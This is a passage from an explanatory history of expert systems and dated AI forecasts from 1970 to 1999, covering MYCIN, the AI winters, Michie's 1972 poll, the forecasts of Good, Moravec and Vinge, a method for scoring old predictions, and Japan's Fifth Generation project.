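# How Predictions About AI from the Expert-Systems Era Turned Out

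## What were expert systems, and how can old predictions about them be scored?

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice or makes decisions in a narrow field by applying rules that specialists supplied. American university researchers built the first ones in the late 1960s and the 1970s, for jobs such as working out the structure of a chemical compound or choosing a treatment for a blood infection. In the 1980s companies and governments spent heavily on them. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that by the end of that decade English-language texts used the phrase "expert systems" about as often as "artificial intelligence" (AI).

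Between the early 1970s and the late 1990s, researchers, governments, market analysts and popular authors made many dated predictions about what machines would be able to do, how much money AI would earn and whose jobs it would take. Most of those dates have now passed, so the predictions can be checked.

In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) took the word "expert" to imply narrow specialization as well as competence, and thought the narrowness often explained the systems' success. They also knew of the complaint that such systems raised unrealistic expectations.

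### How an expert system reached a conclusion

An expert system had two main parts. The knowledge base held the rules and facts of the field, and the inference engine applied them to each case. Filling the knowledge base was the slow step. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialist to discuss the mistakes.

Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983), in *Expert Systems*, a guide for clients of the British consultancy Butler Cox, explained the mechanism with a toy program that identified animals using 15 rules. Four rules of that kind are enough to show it:

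1. If the animal has hair or gives milk, it is a mammal.
2. If the animal eats meat, it is a carnivore.
3. If the animal has claws, forward-facing eyes and pointed teeth, it is a carnivore.
4. If the animal is a mammal and a carnivore, and is tawny with dark spots, it is a cheetah.

Suppose a user has seen a tawny animal with hair, dark spots, claws, forward-facing eyes and pointed teeth, but has not seen it eat. The engine starts from a possible conclusion, "cheetah", and works backwards. Rule 4 requires a mammal, and rule 1 identifies the animal as one from its hair. Rule 4 also requires a carnivore. Rule 2 does not apply because the user has not seen the animal eat, but rule 3 identifies it as a carnivore from its claws, eyes and teeth. The colour and spots also match, so the engine concludes that the animal is a cheetah. If the teeth had been blunt, the engine would have rejected "cheetah"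 and tried the next animal on its list.

This procedure is called backward chaining. An engine can also start from the facts and work out what follows from them, which is called forward chaining. Either way, it keeps a record of the rules it has used, so it can print them when the user types "why" or "how". Many people in the field thought this ability to show its reasoning was the most distinctive feature of an expert system.

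These four rules would also identify a leopard as a cheetah. Researchers used the term brittleness for this tendency of expert systems to give wrong answers, without warning, in cases their rules don't cover. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a story in which the AI pioneer John McCarthy supposedly told a medical program that a male patient had undergone amniocentesis, a test performed in pregnancy. The program accepted the information without flagging an error.

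That program was MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Its rules had the same form as the animal rules, plus a number for the specialist's confidence. One states that if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is "suggestive evidence (0.6)" that it belongs to the group *Bacteroides*. MYCIN began with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978. When its developers asked physicians to judge the therapies it recommended, a majority found 70% of them acceptable.

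MYCIN also had a commercial legacy. Because its rules were separate from its inference engine, a colleague could remove the medical rules and keep the engine. The result was a "shell", an expert system without rules, to which a buyer could add knowledge of another subject, such as tax planning or mechanical structures. Several companies sold shells in the 1980s. Others sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used.

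### Why researchers turned to narrow expertise

The first generation of AI researchers had aimed for a much more general program, one that could solve any kind of problem as people do. Their usual method was search, in which a program generates the possible steps, then the steps that could follow each of those, until some chain reaches the goal. The possibilities multiply quickly. In the puzzle where eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame, 181,440 arrangements are reachable from any starting position. With fifteen tiles in a four-by-four frame, the number is more than ten trillion.

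Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford argued from the mid-1960s that his colleagues had picked problems that were too large and vague, and that they would learn more from a well-chosen specific one. Many of them found this uninteresting. Feigenbaum set out the principles of "knowledge engineering" in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), and by then he could point to programs that performed at expert level in science and medicine. Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995) describes the change as a move from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", each competent in one specialty.

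Sponsors pushed in the same direction. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, connects tighter AI funding in the 1970s with doubts about defence spending after the Vietnam War. SRI, the California research institute where Nilsson worked, is an example. In April 1975 his group demonstrated a program that guided an apprentice through assembling an air compressor, and it wanted $2.2 million over three years to do the same for a jeep engine. A manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wrote that he could not see how to defend this as a near-term application. He ended the project later that year, and some of the group moved on to expert systems.

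Narrow fields were also convenient. Chang and colleagues point out that Stanford's early projects stayed with medicine and chemistry partly because the knowledge was already in print, the experts were on the university's staff and public money was available. So the turn to expertise reflected what people would pay for as well as a scientific lesson.

It also changed what people predicted. In a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources of many old forecasts and found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI (a machine able to do about the full range of an adult's intellectual work) as a medium-term prospect. His impression is that the excitement of the early 1980s was about commercially useful narrow programs. If he is right, it is a mistake to count the disappointments of the 1980s as another failed promise of human-level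 AI.

### A chronology, 1970 to 1999

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | *Life* magazine reports that a machine with average human intelligence is three to eight years away |
| 1973 | The critical Lighthill report leads the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities; Stanford's MYCIN team applies successfully for a US federal grant |
| 1977 | Feigenbaum presents knowledge engineering to an international AI conference |
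| 1980 | Researchers found the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI); the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation starts using XCON, an expert system for configuring orders |
| 1981–82 | Japan announces and then launches the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that reason |
| 1983 | DARPA starts its Strategic Computing program, which spends just over $1 billion in ten years |
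| 1985 | Commercial investment runs at roughly $1 billion a year |
| 1987 | AAAI membership peaks at 16,421; DARPA gives up its flagship project for a self-driving land vehicle |
| 1987–89 | DARPA's budget for basic AI and Strategic Computing research falls from $47 million to $31 million |
| 1993 | Japan extends the Fifth Generation project by two years to spread its results |
| 1996 | AAAI membership levels off at between 4,000 and 5,000 |
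| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov |
| 1999 | Inference Corporation, a leading seller of shells, passes to new owners |

Such a fall in funding and interest is usually called an "AI winter", a play on "nuclear winter". *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records an early use of the phrase. Drew McDermott of Yale told a conference in 1984 that some people were using it for a collapse that he thought unlikely.

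Historians disagree about how many AI winters there were. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, counts one from the mid-1970s to 1980 and another from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. A piece in Communications of the ACM instead describes the 1970s as a time of steady growth and the later slump as lasting two decades. Nilsson writes that the boom was already under way by 1975 and that the winter after it lasted "only for a season". The budget and membership figures leave little doubt about a sharp fall after 1987. The evidence for a general winter in the 1970s is weaker. Britain's cuts were severe, but Nilsson writes that the promise of applications sustained overall funding.

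### Who made the forecasts

Researchers needed grants, and increasingly they also ran companies. Feigenbaum campaigned for massive public investment in expert systems and co-founded three companies. Nilsson, who spent fifty years in the field, concedes that AI researchers had motives to exaggerate. When he ran SRI's AI centre in the early 1980s, colleagues from other departments wanted his help with their proposals to the Defense Department. He thought they mainly wanted him to "sprinkle a little AI" on them.

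When a government agency published a date, it was usually also asking for a budget. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, knew that he had to promise specific military applications to sell Strategic Computing to Congress. Dates in such a plan are part forecast and part target. An agency can miss a target because it lost interest or money, even if the technology was feasible.

Market analysts sold their reports to companies that were thinking of buying the technology, and sometimes to the companies selling it. Butler Cox's subscribers were mostly large organisations, with what the firm called "an important minority" of suppliers. Chang and colleagues listed 41 expert systems and told these subscribers that only one had made a genuine commercial impact, and that expert systems would not revolutionise data processing in the next five years. That is less optimistic than one might expect from a firm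 with such clients, which suggests that a forecaster's interest is a reason to examine a forecast more closely but a poor guide to what the forecast will be.

Popular authors needed readers, and dramatic claims attract them. The categories overlap, since Feigenbaum co-wrote one of the most influential popular books of the period, a warning about Japan's plans. The sceptics had stakes too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and was still defending its thesis twenty years later in *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The mathematician Jacob Schwartz, who wrote a sober essay on the limits of AI, ran DARPA's computing office from 1987 to 1989 and oversaw cuts to AI research. The projects he cancelled included one of Nilsson's, which may have biased Nilsson's account of the cuts, although Nilsson calls Schwartz's essay one of the most penetrating assessments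 of the field.

### Turning a forecast into a verdict

A forecast can be scored once it has a claim, a test and a deadline. People who make a bet have to specify all three. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and another AI researcher, Donald Michie, that no program would beat him in a chess match within ten years. In August 1978 Levy played the reigning computer champion in Toronto and won the bet, with three wins, one loss and one draw.

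Few forecasts are this clear, but most can be put in the same form. A forecast can then receive one of five verdicts. It is right if it passed its test by the deadline, late if it passed after the deadline but before December 2026, and wrong if the deadline has gone by and the predicted event still has not happened. It is not yet due if the deadline is in the future, and too vague to judge if no reasonable reader could say what would count as success. If a forecaster gave a range, such as three to eight years, the fair deadline is the later end.

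Negative forecasts have to be scored separately. A forecast of "not within five years" can be right or wrong, but it can't be late. A forecast of "never" has no deadline, so a single counterexample can disprove it, but it can't be confirmed however long we wait.

"Late" covers everything from a near miss to half a century, so it helps to have a number as well. The delay ratio is the time the event took, divided by the time the forecast allowed:

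delay ratio = (year of the event − year of the forecast) ÷ (deadline − year of the forecast)

In an invented example, an analyst predicts in 1982 that half of a country's large banks will use expert systems to approve loans by 1990, eight years later. If the banks reach that share in 2002, it has taken 20 years, and the delay ratio is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5. If they had reached it in 1988, the ratio would be 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and the prediction would be scored as right. If they still have not reached it in 2026, the ratio can't be calculated yet, but it would be at least 44 ÷ 8 = 5.5, and that minimum rises each year.

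In 1957, before the expert-systems era, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. If Deep Blue's victory in 1997 counts, it took 40 years, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is 4.

The delay ratio exaggerates the error in short forecasts. A prediction for two years ahead that comes true after five scores 2.5, the same as the imaginary analyst's, though it missed by three years and the analyst's missed by twelve. The ratio can also be calculated only for things that eventually happened, so an average of delay ratios leaves out the worst failures and makes a group of forecasters look more accurate than it was.

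### Where scoring goes wrong

Much of the vagueness in old forecasts comes from small words. Chang and colleagues, discussing the views of Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's creators, warn that the understanding needed to free expert systems from their limits "may not be achieved in the next 20 years". This gives a timeframe, but "may not" is compatible with any outcome. Their statement about data processing is better because "will not" commits them to one. "Revolutionise" is a loose word, but on any ordinary reading no such revolution had come by September 1988, so the forecast was right.

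Hardly anyone remembers that forecast, which illustrates a problem with scoring old predictions: spectacular ones get quoted for decades, while dull ones that come true are forgotten. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one well-known AI collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A score based on that collection mainly measures how those people did, and may be a poor guide to what the field as a whole expected.

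Famous forecasts also get distorted. *Life* attributed its "three to eight years" forecast to Marvin Minsky of MIT, who denied having said it. The article was carelessly written and gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. In his other well-known forecast, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". But he went on to describe the jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, so he was not obviously predicting human-level AI. It is safer to score original passages than excerpts, and to leave disputed quotations out of the count.

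Outside records of what happened are better evidence than self-assessments by companies or forecasters. The best-known figure for the benefits of expert systems, $40 million a year at Digital Equipment, came from the company itself. Forecasters sometimes admit that they were wrong, but this is rare. Roger Schank of Yale admitted in 1984 that he had not done what he had thought a decade earlier he could do in ten years.

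The last difficulty is that people can change the test after the event. SRI's PROSPECTOR, an expert system for geologists, produced a map predicting where molybdenum ore lay at Mount Tolman in Washington State. A mining company had already drilled more than 200 holes in part of the area. Its later drilling confirmed both a large body of ore that nobody had known about and the areas the program had marked as barren. Then the minerals market slumped and the site became unprofitable to mine. The prediction was right about the ore, but someone judging PROSPECTOR by whether it made anyone rich could still count it as a failure.

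Names change over time, as tests do. Senator reports that people came to see expert systems as a failed technology, and that the same kind of rule-processing became a standard feature of database software. Companies now sell "business rule engines" that work on if-then statements just as the old inference engines did. The technology seems to have nearly disappeared if one counts only products labeled "expert system", but ordinary business software still includes programs that run on if-then rules.

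## When did people expect machines as intelligent as humans?

The best evidence of what AI researchers expected at the start of the expert-systems era is an opinion poll from 1972. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh University, reported it in the *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He describes the respondents as 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. They estimated how many years it would take for a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" to exist, choosing from 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50.

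Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, gives the shares as follows (they add up to 101% because of rounding).

| Answer | Share of respondents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None, but wrong if it happened by 2022 |

Other readings of the data differ slightly. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) labels the values 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 from Michie's graph as percentages. They add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Grace's *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) gives the number of respondents as 63, which is close to that total. The shares would then be about 29%, 31% and 40%, which doesn't change the conclusions.

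Michie published little about how the poll worked, and *Michie Survey*, a later summary by AI Impacts, says it is unclear whether he ran it himself. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, has since found from an archive that Michie first used the questionnaire in June 1972, at a meeting of ten researchers and industry figures on Lake Como. He gave each of them two copies, one for the first day and one for the last. He later circulated the same questions to the larger group.

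The median answer in the larger group was 50 years, later than the 30 to 40 years typical of the surveys Grace compared it with, most of which were taken after 2005. The options were coarse, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers of the time all expected success soon. The poll also has far more respondents than there are surviving individual forecasts. The best-known collection has only 11 other forecasts from before 1980.

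Michie treated the results only as opinion and wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress. Muehlhauser adds that respondents apparently gave no confidence levels, so someone who thought twenty years only slightly more likely than fifty counts the same as someone who was certain of twenty.

### What counts as adult human level?

The dates predicted by the first two groups in the table have passed. No computer had the intelligence of an adult human in 1992, and few people would say that one did at the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Whether one does in December 2026 depends on the test. The best AI models outdo nearly all adults at mathematics and programming, and someone who counts only work done on a computer could argue that they have reached the adult level. But people still do nearly all of the world's nursing, plumbing and building.

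Michie's question didn't specify a test for human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom found the notion of "human-level" elusive, so they avoided the phrase in their survey and asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later saw that "most professions" was also ambiguous. It could mean most of the entries on a list of occupations, or the occupations in which most people work. A machine that could replace every kind of analyst but no cleaners or drivers might meet the first definition but not the second.

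Michie would probably have wanted a demanding test. In the same article he argued that every adult is a "Grandmaster" at finding their way around and handling objects, but doesn't notice the skill because everyone has it. He thought a trip to the tobacconist was a much harder problem for a machine than the Apollo flight to the Moon. The spacecraft's computer worked in a world that a few equations could describe, but on the way to the shop the stairs might be blocked, the door locked or the weather bad.

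The choice of test changes the verdicts less than one might expect. If adult-level intelligence arrived in 2026, the fifty-year and twenty-year answers were both too early, with delay ratios of 54 ÷ 50 = 1.08 and 54 ÷ 20 = 2.7. If it still hasn't arrived, both answers are wrong and these ratios are minimums. In either case, the people who said "more than 50 years" were right. The fifty-year answer would be right only if the test were easy enough for the systems of 2022 to pass.

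### Good's four dates

One of the papers Michie selected for the Lake Como meeting was by I. J. Good, a statistician and his close friend since they worked together as wartime codebreakers. Good is unusual because he made four forecasts over eleven years and put a date on each.

In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that most of the difficulty lies in building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution but its ancestors spent only the last million or so in human form. He thought that going from there to a machine as capable as a baby would mainly require spending many times more, and that a "baby Newton" would cost only slightly more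 again. People could then educate such a machine and ask it to design a better one, after which he expected science to advance explosively.

He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He based the cost on the brain's roughly ten billion cortical neurons, but added that his estimate might be too high because electronic parts would be much faster than neurons.

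| Forecast made | Predicted event | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | Machines that cause an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | More probable than not by the end of 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | About 1994 (range 1984 to 2004) | 24 |

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected such a machine within a few decades and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

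Muehlhauser describes the last forecast as Good pushing his timeline back. That is fair when compared with the 1962 forecast, which had much the same event in mind, since the expected date became sixteen years later over the eight years between them. The comparison with 1965 is less clear, since a machine in about 1994 would also satisfy that forecast. The 1959 forecast is hard to compare with the others because a useful artificial brain might be much less capable than an ultraintelligent one.

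All four deadlines have passed. Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by December 2026, so the 1970 forecast has a delay ratio of at least 56 ÷ 34, or about 1.6, even using the latest year in Good's range. The 1962 forecast has a delay ratio of at least 64 ÷ 16, or 4.

Good's fallback prediction was more accurate. He wrote in 1962 that machines might turn out to have a ceiling, although he thought it "odds on" that they would not. If they did, they would be "merely fantastically useful". They would retrieve information, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. This describes the chatbots of the early 2020s well.

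### What Minsky, Simon and McCarthy said

The most quoted forecast of the period comes from an article by Brad Darrach in *Life* in November 1970, which attributed to Marvin Minsky the prediction that a machine would be as intelligent as a human in "three to eight years". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this was wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years".

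Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and told an interviewer in the 1990s that the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael of SRI also disputed Darrach's article, which was about SRI's mobile robot Shakey and described it hurrying from office to office. Raphael said that his group had never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was in the middle of changing computers. The histories that Muehlhauser consulted support the researchers' accounts, and the only evidence for the quotation is Darrach's word.

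Even without that prediction, Minsky was not a cautious forecaster. In 1967 he wrote in his own name that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, he was wrong, because the problem had not been substantially solved by 1997. In 1961 he had said that machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence within our lifetime, which is too vague to judge.

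Herbert Simon did forecast that machines would be able to do "any work" by 1980, but the meaning of his words is disputed. He was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, which holds that it is most efficient for each worker to do the tasks where their relative advantage is greatest. Machines would take the tasks they were relatively best at, leaving people those where the machines' lead was smallest, such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground and serving customers face to face. He expected people to do "somewhat less" of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

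Muehlhauser concludes from this that Simon may not have meant human-level AI, which seems a little generous. Comparative advantage applies even when one party is better at everything, so it doesn't weaken Simon's technical claim, which he introduced with the word "technologically". Read literally, that claim was wrong in 1980. The context does show that Simon expected modest social consequences, so people who quote the sentence as a prophecy of mass replacement have misread him.

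John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, seems to have started out as an optimist. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that the laboratory's original goal in 1963 was to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In a 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy still had no doubt that machines would eventually manage any intellectual task humans can do. But he thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme with a substantial chance of producing it by a specific time. He compared the task to using DNA to design an artificial animal that would have chosen properties and breed true.

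Reporters kept asking John McCarthy when machines would be as intelligent as humans. In 1977 he told one that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. A year later he gave the same range for domestic robots. By 1981 Marvin Minsky was quoting McCarthy's range as four to 400 years.

McCarthy's 1977 range runs from 1982 to 2477. The later end counts as the deadline, so the forecast isn't due for another 451 years. McCarthy didn't say how likely he thought the early part of the range was, so the forecast can't guide anyone's plans. As an admission of ignorance, it was sounder than any forecast that named a specific date. He explained that the field still needed conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody knows how to predict when those will come.

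### Few dates between 1971 and 1992

After Good's forecast of 1970, people published very few dates for human-level AI for the next two decades. Only three of the 65 forecasts by individuals in the collection Muehlhauser examined are from 1971 to 1992. Two are by Moravec and one is by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three are based on trends in computing power and have little to do with expert systems. This evidence is a large part of Muehlhauser's case that the excitement of the early 1980s was about narrow commercial products.

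Leading researchers' statements to their sponsors fit this pattern. *Artificial Intelligence Research* (Feigenbaum, 1975), a briefing on the state of the field, looks ahead only five years. The business press was often sceptical too. A 1984 *Fortune* article called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but argued that they had no more claim to "intelligence" than many conventional programs. It predicted that they would improve on human experts in very few jobs.

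Some evidence suggests otherwise. In a *Fortune* article two years earlier, the same author compared genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution and asked whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. Muehlhauser dismisses this as a hook, since the rest of the article is about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. He is probably right about the author, but a hook has to appeal to readers, so the idea must have had some currency outside the field.

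The collection is also missing several forecasts that Muehlhauser came across, so the count of three in 22 years is a minimum.

More seriously, nobody seems to have polled the researchers. Muehlhauser knows of no survey about human-level AI between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005. About a quarter of Michie's respondents expected it by 1992, and many of them must still have been working when the expert-systems boom began. They may have changed their minds or learned not to say such things in print. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT as a student in 1974, remembered finding the AI laboratory in "explosive growth" and wondering whether general intelligence could be far off. A few years later, he said, the problems were "looking more difficult".

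The claim that companies and governments were paying for narrow products looks well supported. We know much less about what researchers privately believed in 1983, although surviving recollections suggest they were growing more cautious.

### Moravec's extrapolation from the brain

Moravec explained how he reached his forecasts. His fullest account, in the book *Mind Children* (1988), has four steps.

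1. **Measure a part of the brain that engineers can imitate.** Moravec chose the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement. It handles about a million image points ten times a second. A robot vision program needs roughly 100 calculations per point for the same job, which makes a billion calculations a second.
2. **Scale up.** He judged that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much as the retina. That gives ten trillion calculations a second.
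3. **Find the price trend.** The computing power that a dollar buys had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, which is the same as doubling every two years.
4. **Read off the date.** The fastest supercomputers of the late 1980s managed around ten billion calculations a second, so they were short by a factor of 1,000. On the trend, that takes twenty years.

Moravec concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

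Moravec's two forecasts were right about computing power per dollar, and the hardware arrived early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers that ran at just over ten trillion calculations a second and cost about $5 million. In 2020 Microsoft started selling a games console, the Xbox Series X, with a peak speed of twelve trillion calculations a second for $499. The delay ratios are about 0.7 and 0.8, though the comparison is rough because these machines' calculations are not quite the same as Moravec's.

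If computers double in power every two years, underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of ten makes the predicted date less than seven years too early. Moravec raised his estimate tenfold in the late 1990s, to 100 trillion instructions per second, and this made little difference to his argument.

Virginia Tech's cluster was faster than earlier machines but no closer to general intelligence. When Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013, after the supercomputer deadline had passed, the median respondent saw a 50% chance of a machine able to do most human jobs by 2040.

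One reason is that Moravec estimated the computing power needed to *run* a mind but left out the power needed to create one. Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts a program's internal numbers using an enormous set of examples. Training OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. A machine running at Moravec's figure of ten trillion calculations a second would have needed about a thousand years to do this, and GPT-3 was still well short of an adult human's intelligence. Evolution and childhood also train the brain, but step 2 does not count that training.

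In 1988, Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038. He didn't claim that intelligence would appear as soon as the hardware did. Waltz, also writing in 1988, made this distinction more explicitly. He expected hardware comparable to the brain by about 2017 and human-level AI about twenty years later, so his forecast isn't due until about 2037.

### Vinge's window

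The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew on both Moravec's trend and Good's ultraintelligent machine in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and people can no longer foresee what follows. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for accelerating technical progress in general, but Vinge insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essential part.

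In 1993, Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He knew of the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he added fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil's popular books later made such forecasts famous.

Vinge's two statements need separate verdicts. His thirty-year deadline passed in 2023 without superhuman intelligence across the board. His window of 2005 to 2030 is still open, so that forecast is not yet due. Saying he would be "surprised" by a date outside the window does not translate into a probability, but it does commit him to an early and a late limit. The early limit has held, because superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005. If it arrives in 2030, it will fall within the window but will have taken 37 years instead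 of the original thirty, a delay ratio of 37 ÷ 30, or about 1.2.

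## Did Japan's Fifth Generation project meet its targets?

Japan's Fifth Generation project was the best-known AI plan of the 1980s. In October 1981, a committee working for the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) told an international conference that Japan would spend about ten years developing a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then very dense chips. Fifth-generation computers were meant to draw conclusions from stored knowledge and communicate with users in ordinary language.

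The project reached its main speed target roughly on time. It missed or dropped most of its other targets, and its machines had almost no commercial effect. Whether it failed depends a good deal on whose promises one judges it by, because the committee, the institute that did the work and foreign commentators promised different things.

### Who promised what

The committee made the most detailed promises. Its chairman, Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University, wrote that the machines' intelligence would be "greatly improved to match that of a human being". *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (Gaines, 1984) went through the plan's 27 projects, most of which had numerical targets and schedules. The translation project aimed for a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, with people translating the rest, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation. A "phonetic typewriter" would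 take dictation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and another program would play the board game Go at amateur grade 1.

Gaines called the project's targets for speech and question answering "not very demanding at the current state of the art".

ICOT, the institute that MITI set up in 1982 to run the project, concentrated on a narrower goal that the committee had also set: building a prototype computer with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and one billion logical inferences (single steps of applying a rule) per second. This description of the goal comes from Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, as relayed in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993).

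ICOT's research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, recalled in 1992 that the planners had removed machine translation and most pattern recognition from the project's practical goals before the launch, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, a chapter in a recent online history of AI. If so, they didn't make the change clear, since Gaines was still describing all 27 projects as ICOT's programme two years after the launch. Fuchi did try to lower expectations of quick profits. He told Creative Computing (1984) that the purpose was to develop basic technology, and that anyone who wanted short-term benefits didn't need a national project.

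In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was pursuing economic dominance through machines that process knowledge. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) for the magazine Reason, John McCarthy picked out two main claims in the book, that knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s and that America would be in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete.

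### Why Japan bet on logic

MITI was worried about a shortage of programmers. Hardware was improving much faster than anyone could write software for it, and KubeDojo cites a 1984 speech in which a senior MITI official projected a large shortfall of software staff by 1990. Logic programming seemed to offer a solution, because the programmer states what is true and leaves the computer to work out the steps.

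For example, a programmer enters two facts, that Aiko is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Chie. The programmer then adds the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Aiko's grandchildren, the computer looks for a Y that fits the first half of the rule and finds Ben. It then looks for a Z that fits the second half and finds Chie. The programmer doesn't have to write a procedure for finding grandchildren, and the computer can use the same rule to find Chie's grandparents.

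The second attraction was that logic seemed to suit parallel hardware, in which many processors work at once. Suppose a person qualifies for a pension by being over 65 or by being disabled. One processor can check the person's age while another checks for disability, and neither has to wait for the other. Gaines pointed out that "and" is harder to divide between processors than "or". In the grandparent rule, both conditions have to hold for the same Y, so two processors have to keep exchanging information.

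National pride was also a factor. Shapiro (1992) quoted his own report from ten years earlier, in which he wrote that the project would refute accusations that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad. American laboratories mostly used Lisp, so building everything on logic programming would at least look different. But logic programming was itself a European idea, which McCarthy credited to Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London. He also reported that some Japanese scientists thought the project still looked too much to the West.

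Gaines had an economic explanation for the committee's interest in speech and translation. By 1984 the world's chip makers were producing the equivalent of 25 chips per person per year, and he thought only consumers could absorb future production. Computers would therefore have to be easy for consumers to use, which was a particular problem in Japan because written Japanese needs about 3,500 characters. The keyboards that printers used had plastic overlays with 2,000 characters each. Software that converts phonetic typing into characters eventually made ordinary keyboards good enough, so speech input became much less urgent.

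### What ICOT built

ICOT started with Prolog, the main logic programming language. Its first workstation was running by December 1983 and made about 30,000 inferences per second. But Prolog tries rules one at a time, in the order the programmer wrote them, and goes back to try another when one fails. Furukawa called this lack of concurrency a serious problem, because the whole plan depended on doing many things at once.

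Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, found the solution by drawing on work by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory and by Ehud Shapiro. In Ueda's language, each rule starts with a test called a guard. Processors can check several guards at the same time, but as soon as one rule passes, the program commits to it and abandons the others. Hundreds of processors therefore don't have to keep track of every untried alternative. But the program can't return to an abandoned rule, so the programmer has to do more of the work that Prolog did automatically. ICOT built its main language, KL1, on this design.

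ICOT then used KL1 for nearly everything, including an operating system, PIMOS, with about 133,000 lines of code, and programs that proved theorems and reasoned about legal cases. Japanese computer companies built five models of "parallel inference machine" to run KL1. According to *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*, the largest model could have up to 512 processors, two others up to 256 each and the smallest two 16 each.

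The table compares the committee's targets with what the project had by 1992.

| Target | By 1992 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype that makes 100 million to one billion inferences per second | About 250 million for the largest machine; a peak of 128 million for a 256-processor machine | Met, towards the lower end |
| About 1,000 processors in the prototype | Up to 512 in one machine; up to 1,056 across all five | Missed |
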